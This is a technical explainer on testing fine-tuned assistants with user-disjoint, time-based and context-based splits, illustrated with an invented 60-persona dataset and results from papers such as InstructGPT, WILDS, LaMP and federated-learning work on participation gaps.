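# Testing fine-tuned assistants on users and deployment contexts they were not trained on

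## Why test on people the model was not trained on

Evaluators test an AI assistant on unseen users to estimate how well it will serve people whose data was not used to train it. A company typically trains its model on conversations with existing customers, or on the judgments of a few dozen contractors, and then opens the product to everyone else. Evaluators therefore divide their data by person, so that nobody in the test also supplied training examples. They often divide it by setting too, because an assistant trained on office correspondence may end up answering questions in a pharmacy's app.

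To build an assistant, developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller collection of examples of the behaviour they want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, an early assistant. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the assistant to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this procedure fits the assistant to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people".

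Here, a persona is a description of a user, real or synthetic, under which an evaluator groups examples. It may be a paragraph about a retired teacher who dislikes jargon, or just an account number with a history attached. Much current work uses the same word for the character the assistant plays. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, separates the two senses. In role-playing, researchers assign a persona to the model, while in personalization the model takes account of the user's persona. The "Assistant persona" in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) and the persona vectors in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) both use the role-playing sense. Anyone who searches the literature for "unseen personas" will have to separate the two senses.

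The deployment context is the setting in which people use the assistant, made up of its purpose, subject area, interface and system prompt. The system prompt is the standing instruction that an operator gives the model before any user types. The same person may want a long, careful answer from a tax helper on a laptop and four words from a voice assistant in a car. Metadata are the fields attached to each example that record its persona and context. They are indispensable because nobody can divide a log by user without user identifiers.

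Evaluators divide the examples into three sets. They train the model on the training set and use the validation set to make choices, such as how long to train or which of several versions to keep. They leave the test set untouched until they have made those choices, because the version that scores best on the validation set probably owes part of its lead to luck. The simplest method is a row-level split, which assigns rows of the table to sets at random. The same user then usually has examples in both the training and test sets. A user-disjoint split assigns whole users, so all of a person's examples are in one set. Users in the test set are "unseen" only in the sense that they are absent from the fine-tuning data. The pretraining data may well include text from similar people, or even the same people's public writing.

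### How a familiar user flatters the score

Suppose Ana always wants bullet points and opens every request with "quick one", while Ben wants full paragraphs and writes formally. Each supplies fifty examples, and a row-level split happens to put forty of each person's in the training set and ten in the test set. From the eighty training examples, the model can learn to use bullets after "quick one". That rule works on all of Ana's test requests, and the model gets a perfect score.

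Carla then signs up. Like Ana, she begins with "quick one", but she reads on her phone and wants a single plain sentence. The model keeps giving her bullets. It had still earned a perfect score because all twenty test requests came from Ana and Ben, whose habits it had learned in training. If the evaluator had kept all of Ana's examples out of training, the model would have answered her in Ben's paragraphs, and its score would have dropped. The rule does no harm while Ana is the customer, but the score is misleading when someone uses it to predict how well the model will serve new users.

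Medical researchers made the same mistake with data from phones and wearable sensors. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) imagined a program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Its data come from two healthy people, who walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients, who walk at 0.6 and 0.2. With ten records from each person and a row-level split, the program is right 100% of the time, because a speed of 0.4 identifies one of the healthy people. If that person is left out of training, the nearest speeds belong to patients. Accuracy falls to roughly 50%, no better than chance.

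Saeb and colleagues then measured the effect on real recordings from 30 people, whose phones registered six activities such as walking and sitting. With a row-level split, the error rate was 2% with only two people in the data and hardly changed as they added more. When they split by person, the error rate fell from 27% with two people to between 7% and 9% with thirty. They also ran a simulation, where they could generate new people and so knew the true error on them. Splitting by person came close to the true error, while the row-level split gave a figure that was far too low. The gap narrowed as the simulated group grew, because individuals are harder to identify in a larger group, but it remained with 32 people. Almost half of the published studies they reviewed had used the row-level split.

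Writers can be recognised from their prose. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three collections of examples that paid crowdworkers had written to test language understanding. They fine-tuned BERT, a standard language model of the time, and found that it could often identify who had written a question. For the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, one of the three collections, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was between 0.76 and 0.91. They also tested models on writers left out of the training data. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions by 84 people, accuracy on five groups of unseen writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size, though the largest drop is based on only about 44 questions. On the other two collections, accuracy fell in roughly half the cases and rose in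 others.

Geva and colleagues tested whether accuracy was lower on unseen writers because those writers had written harder questions. They moved between 10% and 30% of a held-out writer's questions into the training set while keeping its size constant. For the most productive writers of OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points, which is hard to explain if the questions were intrinsically difficult. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, a far larger dataset with about 400,000 examples from 380 writers. So the drop in accuracy on unseen writers is worst when a few people wrote most of a small dataset, as is the case for many fine-tuning sets.

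Not everyone accepted splitting the data by person as a remedy. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) printed an exchange between Saeb's group and two of its reviewers. Max Little objected that changing the split does not fix a model that has learned to rely on identity. He added that if people differ a great deal, leaving some out makes the training data unlike the test data, so the model may learn less than it could have. Both are good reasons to doubt that the split fixes the model, but it is still useful as a measurement, because an assistant faces the same mismatch when it meets a new user. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, said that a method meant for new patients needs to be tested on new patients, while one that follows a known patient needs to be tested on that patient's later records. Little suggested running both kinds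 of split and treating an unexpected difference between the results as a sign that the model may be relying on identity.

### How the practice spread

Dialogue researchers were already holding out personas for testing in 2018, when Zhang, Dinan and colleagues built PersonaChat for *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. The dataset contains 10,907 conversations between crowdworkers who each played a persona. Other crowdworkers had written the 1,155 personas, each at least five short sentences long. One describes a vegetarian who likes swimming and has a new job in advertising. The researchers set aside 100 personas for validation and 100 for testing, leaving 955 for training. Because crowdworkers were acting out short profiles, a good test result is weaker evidence about real people with habits of their own. A model could receive the profile of the speaker whose lines it had to produce, the profile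 of the other speaker, or both, so "persona" in PersonaChat can mean either the character the model plays or the person it talks to.

Amazon-WILDS tests models on reviews by real people who are not in the training data. It is one of ten datasets in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which were assembled to study what happens when test data differ from training data. The task is to predict a reviewer's star rating from the text of a product review. The metadata include the reviewer, the product, its category and the time of the review. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 reviewers. The validation and test sets each have 100,050 reviews by 1,334 other people, with exactly 75 reviews per person. (The paper's main text gives 5,008 training reviewers, but its detailed description gives 1,252, which fits the average of 196 reviews each.) The experiments in *Domain Generalization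 Under Posterior Drift* (2025) use the same split, with 1,252 and 1,334 reviewers.

Koh and colleagues also held out further reviews by 626 of the training reviewers, to compare one model's accuracy on familiar and new people. It averaged 74.7% on the familiar reviewers and 71.9% on the new ones. On a similar set of Yelp reviews, they found no loss on new users. Because the drop differs between datasets, an evaluator cannot estimate accuracy on new users by subtracting a fixed amount from a row-level score.

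The practice spread to assistants with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from any one customer and split the data by user ID, so no customer in the test set appeared in training. They also split the contractors who judged the answers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups, and tested them on the fifth, in rotation. The reward models predicted the preferences of contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of held-out contractors 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, but all the contractors had passed the same screening test and were probably more alike than the public is.

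Testing on new users is still far from universal, even in research on how users differ. For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2025) generated 1,586 synthetic personas from US census data and collected their preferences between pairs of answers. They held 868 of the 3,868 prompts out of training. But each persona has 100 pairs for training and another 100 for testing, so the published split tests a model on new questions from personas it was trained on. Testing on new users would require splitting the pairs again by persona.

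Studies of personalization in other fields also have to choose whether to test on new users or on held-out data from the users they trained on. *The Privacy–Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (Mosaffa and Rafieian, 2026) used 10.3 million ad impressions from 439,157 phone users. Rather than shuffle the impressions, it assigned 60% of the users to training and 40% to the test, each with a complete history. This choice can change what a study concludes. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) found that the advantage of a user's own history over a similar person's shrinks on unseen users.

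### An invented dataset

An invented dataset illustrates these choices. It has 60 personas and 10 deployment contexts, with 5 examples for each combination, for a total of 3,000 examples. Ana, who wants bullet points, is persona P01. The contexts include a bank's customer service chat (C01), a coding helper (C02), and a voice assistant in a car (C10). Each row contains a request, the kind of answer the persona wants, and the two metadata fields.

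| Example | Persona | Context | Request | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P01 | C01 | Quick one: why was my card declined? | Bullet points |
| 6 | P01 | C02 | Quick one: what does this error mean? | Bullet points |
| 51 | P02 | C01 | I should be grateful for an explanation of this charge. | Full paragraphs |
| 3,000 | P60 | C10 | Nearest petrol station? | A few words |

Each persona has 50 examples and each context has 300. Real logs are uneven, because some users write thousands of requests, others write one, and many never use most of the contexts.

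Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 20% of the rows to the test set. That gives 600 test examples, about ten from each persona. Ana would be both tested and unseen in training only if all 50 of her examples landed in the test set, and the chance of that is about 0.2⁵⁰, or one in 10³⁵. Even within a single context, almost every test example has a companion from the same persona in training. Each test example has four such companions, and the chance that none of them is in training is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so this would happen for about one of the 600 test examples. Holding back twelve whole personas also yields 600 test examples, and none of them shares a persona with the training data. All ten contexts still appear in both training and test.

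## Choosing what should be new at test time

When an evaluator holds back twelve whole personas from the invented dataset, the score estimates how well the assistant will serve users who were not in its training data. That score is of little use to a bank with long-standing customers, which needs to know how the assistant will handle the same people's requests next month. Evaluators therefore have to decide what should be new in the test, based on who will use the product, before they split the data.

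| New at test time | In the invented dataset | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from known users | Ten of Ana's 50 requests, picked at random | Checking whether the model has merely memorised its training examples |
| Later examples from known users | Ana's ten most recent requests | A fixed customer base |
| Users | Every request from twelve personas | A public launch |
| Questions | Every request about declined cards, whoever sent it | A new service for existing customers |
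| Users and questions | Requests about declined cards from twelve personas, with neither the personas nor the topic in training | A new service for the public |

Evaluators can also hold out deployment contexts, which divides the data into blocks of users by contexts.

### Later requests from the same people

A time-based split puts each user's most recent examples in the test set and leaves the older ones for training. If an evaluator picks test examples at random instead, the model may train on requests a user sent in June and be tested on ones she sent in May. Once deployed, the model receives only requests sent after its training data was collected, and by then the user may have changed jobs or stopped wanting bullet points.

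This split suits a company that trains a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared model, for each customer. The company can train one only for a customer who has left enough data. Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024), in *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, noted that fine-tuning for individual users cannot work well for "cold-start users", who have little or no history. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) tested private adapters on the users with the longest histories. For writing scientific abstracts, those were 101 users with an average of 1,291 past records each. Such users are a sensible choice for testing whether a private adapter is worthwhile, but the result is little evidence of how well one would work for a customer in his first week.

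Some evaluators split the whole log at a single date instead of splitting each user's history separately. Users who joined after that date then appear only in the test set, so the score mixes known and new users in a proportion that depends on how the service grew. A split by date can also mix known and new subject matter. In *SplitLight*, Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues (2026) found that 34% of the test interactions in a split of Diginetica, an online shopping log, involved products absent from training. The share rose from nearly 20% to 40% over the test period. Evaluators who split by date should report results for known and new users separately.

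### How often new users arrive

Researchers usually test recommender systems, which suggest films or products, on the same users they trained them on. Schnabel (2022), in *Where Do We Go From Here?*, argued that this does not reflect how such systems work in practice, and recommended testing on users or items the system has not seen. Researchers in this field call testing on known users "weak generalization" or "transductive" evaluation, and testing on new users "strong generalization" or "user-inductive" evaluation.

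To support the guideline, Schnabel counted new users and items in five public datasets, treating a user as new on the day of their first rating. The average ranged from 4.4 new users a day in the smallest film dataset to 735.5 in a set of Amazon reviews. Because each user is new only once, this average is just the number of users divided by the length of the log. The share of days with at least one new user is better evidence that arrivals are steady, and it was between 93.5% and 100%. New items appeared on 67% to 96% of days. These are logs of ratings, not of conversations with an assistant, but any assistant open to the public will also keep getting users who were not in its training data.

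### LaMP and LongLaMP offer both splits

Two widely used benchmarks for personalized language models let researchers choose between testing on known users and new ones. One of them, *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), has seven tasks, such as predicting how many stars a reviewer gave a product or writing an email's subject line as its sender would. Each example comes with a profile made up of the user's past inputs and outputs. The user-based setting tests on new users by placing each user in only one of the training, validation and test sets. The time-based setting tests on known users, with their most recent items as the examples and their older items as the profile.

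*LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to longer texts: emails, scientific abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. One setting also keeps users apart. The other puts each user's latest document in the test set, the second latest in validation, the third latest in training and everything earlier in the profile. All users contribute to training, but only some contribute to validation and testing. The Reddit posts had no dates, so *LongLaMP* assigns the posts at random. That task therefore tests new examples from known users, even when a paper lists it under the "temporal" setting.

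Papers that report "results on LaMP" may have used either the user-based or the time-based setting. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) used the time-based one and reported scores on the validation sets because the organisers hold back the test sets. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) describes both settings, and its user-based one has 100 users for training and 50 others for testing. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) has one test set of users picked at random, normally 200 per task, and another of the users least like those in training. The random set is a fair guide to a launch among similar people. The set of least similar users is closer to a stress test and will probably underestimate performance for the average new user.

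LaMP's results on one task suggest how much a model can learn about the people in its training data. The task is to say which of two papers a researcher will cite, so guessing gives 50%. Salemi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, FlanT5-base, and tested it without giving it the researcher's profile. It got 51.8% right in the user-based setting, where the researchers were new to it, and 62.8% in the time-based setting, where it had trained on the same researchers. The time-based questions do not seem to be easier, because a larger model without fine-tuning scored 50.2% on them and 52.0% on the user-based ones. The fine-tuned model had probably learned something about the known researchers or the papers they tend to cite. However, the 11-point difference does not measure how much accuracy drops with new users, because each setting has its own training set and test questions. To measure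 that drop, an evaluator has to test one model on both known and new users.

### The two gaps

A model usually does worse on new users than on its training examples because both the examples and the people are new. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) defines a separate performance gap for each cause. In federated learning, many phones or other devices jointly train one model without sending their data to a central server. Most people who use the model never take part in training it. The definitions also apply to a model trained in the ordinary way on pooled data.

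Let ℓ(w, x) be the loss of model w on example x, a number that is higher when the answer is worse. Suppose K users supply n training examples each. User k's examples come from a distribution Dₖ, and the users themselves come from a population P. Three averages matter, written here with equal weight for every user:

L(train) = (1/K) Σₖ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w, xₖᵢ), the average loss on the training examples

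L(known) = (1/K) Σₖ E[ℓ(w, x)] with x from Dₖ, the expected loss on new examples from the same users

L(new) = E[ℓ(w, x)] with a user c from P and then x from that user's distribution, the expected loss on users in general

The gaps are the differences between neighbouring averages:

out-of-sample gap = L(known) − L(train)

participation gap = L(new) − L(known)

Yuan and colleagues estimated all three averages with a three-way split. They set aside some of the users, for instance 20%, and then 20% of each remaining user's examples. In the invented dataset, this holds back 12 personas, with 600 examples in total, and then 10 of the 50 examples from each of the other 48. The split gives 1,920 training examples, 480 new examples from known personas and 600 examples from new personas.

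Suppose the assistant gives a satisfactory answer to 92% of the training examples, 84% of new examples from known personas and 77% of examples from new personas. The out-of-sample gap is 8 points and the participation gap is 7. An evaluator who held out only the twelve personas would see the 15-point fall from 92% to 77% but couldn't tell how much of it came from each gap. Another assistant might score 92%, 78% and 77%. The total fall is the same, but 14 of the 15 points come from new examples, so recruiting more kinds of user would probably help little. A row-level split gives only the first two figures, so it doesn't measure how well the assistant handles new personas.

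The 2.8-point drop between familiar and new reviewers in Amazon-WILDS was a participation gap. Yuan and colleagues measured both gaps on six datasets. The table gives the accuracies they found with ordinary training on pooled data, in per cent, and the gaps in points.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | New examples, known users | New users | Out-of-sample gap | Participation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
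| EMNIST-10 | Handwritten digits | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| EMNIST-62 | Handwritten digits and letters | 93.8 | 87.1 | 86.1 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, 10 classes | 99.7 | 86.3 | 84.9 | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs, 100 classes | 99.9 | 59.7 | 55.4 | 40.2 | 4.3 |
| Shakespeare | Next character | 60.7 | 57.2 | 56.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| StackOverflow | Next word | 27.9 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

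The participation gap appeared on every dataset, but it was smaller than the out-of-sample gap on all of them except EMNIST-10. With federated training, it ranged from 0.3 to 3.0 points. The two text datasets had some of the smallest gaps, which is mildly reassuring for language models. But the next word in a sentence depends mostly on grammar and topic, which users share, so an assistant that has to match each person's taste in answers could easily have a larger gap. Accuracy on individual new users also had a longer tail at the low end, which the averages hide.

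The photographs in CIFAR don't belong to particular users, so Yuan and colleagues had to invent them. When they used the common approach of giving each artificial user a different mix of classes, say mostly cats and lorries, the participation gap almost disappeared. This happened even on handwritten digits, where dividing the data by actual writer had produced a clear gap. The gap returned when they grouped images that look alike. Similarly, if the synthetic personas used to test an assistant differ only in what they ask about, and not in how they write or what they want from an answer, the test may miss a loss that would appear with real new users.

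### Why more users help

The participation gap tended to shrink as Yuan and colleagues trained on more users. That could have been the effect of more data, so they repeated the experiment on handwritten digits with the total number of examples fixed. The splits ranged from 5% of the writers supplying 128 examples each to 80% supplying 8 each. Accuracy was higher with many writers, both on new writers and on new examples from the writers used in training.

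Wang, Long and Mao (2025), in *Generalization in Federated Learning*, gave a theoretical account. They imagined pairs of users, with a coin toss to decide which member of each pair supplies training data. If nobody can tell from the finished model how the coins fell, the model has not come to depend on who took part, and on average it does equally well on both groups. For losses between 0 and 1, they proved that the expected size of the two gaps together is at most

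√(2A/K) + √(2B/(Kn))

where A is the amount of information the model reveals about which users took part, and B is the amount it reveals about which of their examples it trained on. The first term limits the participation gap and the second the out-of-sample gap. If A and B stay roughly constant, the terms shrink in proportion to 1/√K and 1/√(Kn). Quadrupling the number of examples from each of the 48 personas would then halve the second term and leave the first where it was. Quadrupling the number of personas would halve both. When all users have the same distribution, the first term disappears.

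This is an upper bound on the loss, not a prediction of it. Wang and colleagues found that versions of their bounds came close to the measured gap for small image classifiers trained on two standard datasets, but they did not test language models. The argument also depends on the training users being a random sample of the population the product will serve. If a company trains on its own staff and then launches to the public, adding more staff to the training data will not close the gap.

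### New questions as well as new people

An assistant meets both new requests and new users, and a test can measure the effect of each separately. In *PerceptUI*, Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to predict how a particular person would answer a multiple-choice question about a screen. The model receives the screenshot, the question and a short profile of the participant. One of their datasets, UXCar, has about 500 participants and 30 questions about car displays. They tested the model on familiar questions and participants, on new questions, on new participants, and on both at once. The table gives accuracy in per cent for their system and three of the alternatives they tried.

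| Method | Both familiar | New questions | New participants | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona supplied | 52.18 | 49.36 | 51.74 | 48.92 |
| Persona inferred from the participant's history | 58.61 | 53.80 | 56.22 | 52.40 |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 56.72 | 52.61 | 55.18 | 51.94 |
| PerceptUI | 62.15 | 58.34 | 60.26 | 57.08 |

PerceptUI lost 3.8 points on new questions, 1.9 on new participants and 5.1 when both were new. The dataset had only 30 questions but hundreds of participants, so the model had little variety in questions to learn from. We therefore can't conclude that new questions are generally harder than new people. A dataset with 30 people and 500 questions might well give the opposite result.

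PerceptUI was the most accurate in every column, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it was about as sensitive to novelty as fine-tuning on answers alone. Compared with PerceptUI, fine-tuning on answers alone lost slightly more on new questions (4.1 points), but less on new participants (1.5) and less when both were new (4.8). These figures hardly support Bougie and colleagues' claim that the fine-tuned baselines fell more sharply than their system.

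Testing on new personas and new questions at once uses up a lot of data. If every persona answers every question and the evaluator holds out a fifth of the personas and a fifth of the questions, only 64% of the examples remain for training. Another 16% have a new persona and a familiar question, 16% have a familiar persona and a new question, and 4% are new in both respects, which is 120 examples in a dataset of 3,000.

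### What the model is told about a new user

Suppose the test set includes Carla, who reads on her phone and wants one plain sentence. The evaluator can show the model only her request, add a written profile that says, for example, that she prefers short answers, or add five of her earlier requests with the answers she liked. These options correspond to her first visit to the product, the moment after she fills in a sign-up form, and perhaps her second week. Carla is unseen in all three cases because no one has fine-tuned the model on her data.

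Whether the model sees a new user's history can matter more than how the data is split. In LaMP's user-based setting, a model without fine-tuning chose the right citation 52.0% of the time when it saw only the question, and 69.9% when the prompt included some of the researcher's own papers. Salemi and colleagues list both results as "zero-shot", meaning that the model was not fine-tuned, whatever the prompt contains. Kumar and colleagues use the term the same way in LongLaMP. They also describe their user-based setting as a cold start, although the model can draw on an average of 86 past emails per user in the email task.

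Other papers use "zero-shot" to mean that the test users are new. In *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) refined a single instruction for summarising a user's history into a persona. They used one group of users to write the instruction, another 30 to choose the best version, and 200 more to test it. They call the test "zero-shot" because they did not revise the instruction for those 200 users, but the model still built each persona from that user's own labelled examples. In *PerceptUI*, by contrast, the "zero-shot" rows are for general-purpose models that the researchers prompted without fine-tuning.

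The term "zero-shot" is clearer if reserved for tests in which the model gets no examples from the new user, though it may get a written profile. If the model gets a few past examples, the test measures few-shot adaptation. By that usage, the personalized "zero-shot" scores in LaMP and LongLaMP are few-shot results, as are those of Byrne and colleagues.

Private adapters make the label even harder to apply. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* excluded its test users from the data used to train the shared method, but a private adapter has to be trained on its owner's history. A test user is therefore new to the shared method but not to their own adapter. For such cases, Yuan and colleagues suggested defining participants as the users who contributed to the base model, and comparing them with everyone else after both groups have received their personal fine-tuning.

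Volodkevich and colleagues recommend that researchers describe a split by stating which data they used for training, which they gave the model as input at test time, which they held back as targets, and which they left out. For Carla, researchers might write that they trained on none of her examples, put her five oldest requests and answers in the prompt, used her ten newest as targets, and left out the other 35.

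## Dividing the users into disjoint sets

To make sure that test users are new, evaluators first decide what counts as one user, then merge records that belong to the same user, assign each user to the training, validation or test set, and publish the rule they followed. They have to merge records before assigning users, or two records of the same person may end up in different sets.

### What counts as one user

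Accounts don't always correspond to individual people, since a family may share one account and one person may have separate accounts for work and home. If the test is meant to predict how an assistant will serve the public after launch, both of that person's accounts belong in the same set. A split by user ID, such as the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, keeps each ID in one set but can still put a customer's two IDs in different sets.

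When evaluators can't tell who typed what, splitting the data by a larger unit, such as the household or the company that pays for the accounts, is safer. Colleagues often share templates and copy each other's prompts, so a model trained on one colleague's data may have an advantage when tested on another's. But this leaves fewer groups to divide.

Synthetic personas raise the same problem. If a developer asks a language model for five variations on a retired teacher who dislikes jargon, the personas will have separate IDs but will be too similar to count as five different users. The developer can keep all five in one set or delete four of them.

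### Merging duplicates

Some datasets have no reliable user IDs, so evaluators have to infer which records belong to the same user. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Heirloom* with LaMP's movie-tagging task, in which a model predicts which of 15 tags a user would give a film. Each entry includes its user's history, and several entries may come from the same person. The researchers merged entries that shared more than half of their past items and treated each merged group as one user. That left only 50 users. The most active had tagged 3,190 films, while 19 others had tagged between 92 and 251 each.

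Chen and colleagues don't report how many entries they started with, so the size of the reduction is unknown, but they note that earlier work treated every entry as a separate user. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* lists 918 users for the same task, 92 of them in its random test set. That figure can't be taken as Chen and colleagues' starting count, because the two papers may have used different parts of the release. Still, if many of these 918 users are the same few dozen people, the random test set includes people who also supplied training data. On LaMP's product ratings, however, the merging rule gave more users (22,500) than the hypernetwork paper lists (19,644).

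Anyone who copies the merging rule first has to decide which history the "half" refers to. If a history of 20 films and a history of 200 have 15 films in common, they share 75% of the shorter one but only 7.5% of the longer one. The second decision is how to group entries when A overlaps with B, and B with C, but A and C have little in common. The cautious choice is to put all three in one group.

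Caution makes sense because the two possible mistakes have different costs. If an evaluator wrongly merges two film lovers who tagged the same classics, the dataset has one user fewer. If she fails to merge two records of one person, the test may include someone the model already knows. Suppose that P01 and P37 in the invented dataset are both Ana, and that the evaluator randomly assigns 40 personas to training, 8 to validation and 12 to the test. The chance that one of Ana's records lands in training and the other in the test is

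2 × (40 × 12) / (60 × 59) ≈ 0.27

With five such pairs, the chance that at least one of them straddles the two sets is about 79%.

For synthetic personas, developers can check for duplicates by comparing the descriptions. In *One Prompt Does Not Fit All*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 400 personas of office workers from a public database of occupations, to test whether a system could learn what each of them wants extracted from a document. They converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treated two descriptions as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.92, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. They removed 47 personas as duplicates, 38 for incoherence and 23 for having too few specific preferences, which left 292. They did this before the split, so no pair above the threshold could be separated by it.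 A pair at 0.91 still could, so it is worth reading some of the pairs just below the cutoff.

### Assigning whole users

The simplest method is to shuffle the list of user IDs and split it. Li and colleagues divided their 292 personas 60/20/20 by ID, with a fixed seed. A seed is the starting number for a random generator, and anyone with the same seed, software and list can reproduce the shuffle. Evaluators should choose the seed before they train anything. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to pick 12 test personas out of 60, and an evaluator who tries ten seeds and reports the best score is selecting a group of users on which the assistant happens to score well.

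A fixed seed is less helpful when the data keeps growing. If ten customers join and the evaluator shuffles the longer list, people from last month's test set may move into this month's training set. Hashing the user IDs avoids this, because a hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The evaluator can keep the last two digits of each hash and send users with 00 to 19 to the test set, 20 to 32 to validation and the rest to training. Each user then stays in the same set however many others join. But the set sizes are only approximate. With 60 personas and a 20% share, the test set has 12 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so a shuffle is better for a small, finished dataset.

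When there is no ID, evaluators can also hash the text of a profile, but an extra comma may put the same person in a different set. They need to standardise the text first, though this doesn't help if one person has several different profiles.

Large collections can be hard to split by user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODYSSIM*, combined 62 public datasets into 21.4 million interactions to train models that imitate human behaviour. They kept the test personas out of the training set. Many of their sources, including logs of conversations with chatbots, didn't describe the speaker, so they generated a persona description for each record from the first 60% of the conversation. The collection has 19.7 million unique descriptions, or nearly one per interaction. If someone started three conversations, the three descriptions probably differ, so a split based on them could put that person's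 conversations in both the training and test sets. User identifiers are a better basis for the split where the original log has them.

Test users also have to be kept out of every stage of training. Zhou and colleagues separated training and test personas for the first stage, which drew on the whole collection. On the test set, this stage reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.5 for the standard Qwen3-8B model to 5.0. For the later stage, which prepared the model for 23 benchmarks, they checked only that none of the test rows were in the training data. That training may have included other rows from the same personas, so the final model's average benchmark score of 64.6 may not measure how well it handles new ones.

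Researchers can also divide users without IDs by grouping similar descriptions and assigning each group to one set. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, studied how assistants lose track of a user's preferences over a long conversation. They split their data by persona where it had profile identifiers, and otherwise clustered the persona descriptions and kept each cluster in one set. One of their datasets, ALOE, has 4,800 dialogues for training, 600 for calibration and 600 for testing, and no preference cluster appears in more than one set.

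Clustering usually keeps near-duplicates together. It also makes the test harder, because the training data lacks people who resemble the test users. A new customer will often resemble somebody in the training data, so the score may underestimate performance for the average newcomer. With five large clusters, the test set might contain only one type of user, while thousands of tiny clusters give a result close to a split by individual description. If one person's descriptions differ enough to fall into two clusters, that person can still appear in both the training and test sets.

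### Validation personas and the published rule

The invented dataset has 60 personas with 50 examples each. An evaluator might shuffle the persona IDs with a fixed seed and use the first 40 for training, the next 8 for validation and the last 12 for testing.

| Set | Personas | Examples | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40 | 2,000 | Fine-tuning the model |
| Validation | 8 | 400 | Choosing settings and versions |
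| Test | 12 | 600 | The final score |

The eight validation personas have to be separate from the other 52. Suppose one version of the assistant gives a satisfactory answer to 88% of new examples from the training personas and 75% of examples from new personas, while another scores 84% and 79%. An evaluator who validates on the training personas will choose the first, which is worse for new users. One who validates on the test personas will probably choose the second, but will no longer have an untouched test set.

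Validation users can inform other decisions besides when to stop training. Zhang and colleagues (2026) used their calibration set to pick a version of the model and to set several thresholds. Li and colleagues set their threshold for success at the median loss of the strongest competing method on 50 development personas. If they had set it on the test personas, they could have chosen the value that most favoured their own system, even unintentionally.

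Eight validation personas may be too few for choosing settings, depending on how much personas differ. Once the evaluator has fixed the settings, she can retrain on all 48 training and validation personas before running the test. This gives the model more personas to learn from and still keeps the twelve test personas out of training.

Whoever publishes the result should also publish how they divided the users: what counted as one user, how similar two records had to be before merging, the number of records before and after merging, the seed or hash, and ideally the list of IDs in each set. They should also report any exclusions, with enough detail for readers to judge whether these affected the result. Chen and colleagues left out the user with 3,190 films, who would have supplied 56% of all test items, but ran the main methods on that user separately. They report that including the user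 would have changed their main comparison by at most 0.1 points.

### Typical users or unusual ones

The average score of randomly drawn test users is an estimate of the average among new users from the same population. In a small dataset, a random draw can miss a whole group. If six of the 60 personas use a screen reader, a random draw of 12 test personas has about a one in four chance of including none of them. Evaluators can prevent this by drawing from each group in proportion to its size, which here means drawing one of the six and eleven of the other 54.

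*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* compared choosing test users at random with choosing the users least like those in training. Its hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, turns a description of a user into a small adapter for a language model without any training on that user.

For both draws, the researchers converted each user's profile into an embedding and clustered the embeddings. Their "random" test set took users at random within each cluster, in proportion to the cluster's size, so it resembled the whole population. For the unusual set, they gave each cluster the score

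distance from the other clusters / (1 + number of users in the cluster)

and put the highest-scoring clusters in the test, so that small and isolated groups came first. If a cluster was too big to fit, they took the users farthest from its centre.

The table compares the hypernetwork with the same language model without personalization. The first three rows show results on LaMP and LongLaMP, some of them averages. In the last two, GPT-4o graded how well each answer suited the user, from 1 to 5.

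| Measure | Random users: plain model | Random users: hypernetwork | Unusual users: plain model | Unusual users: hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy, % | 50.5 | 58.0 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Overlap with the user's own text (ROUGE-L, 0 to 100) | 20.7 | 24.4 | 21.1 | 24.3 |
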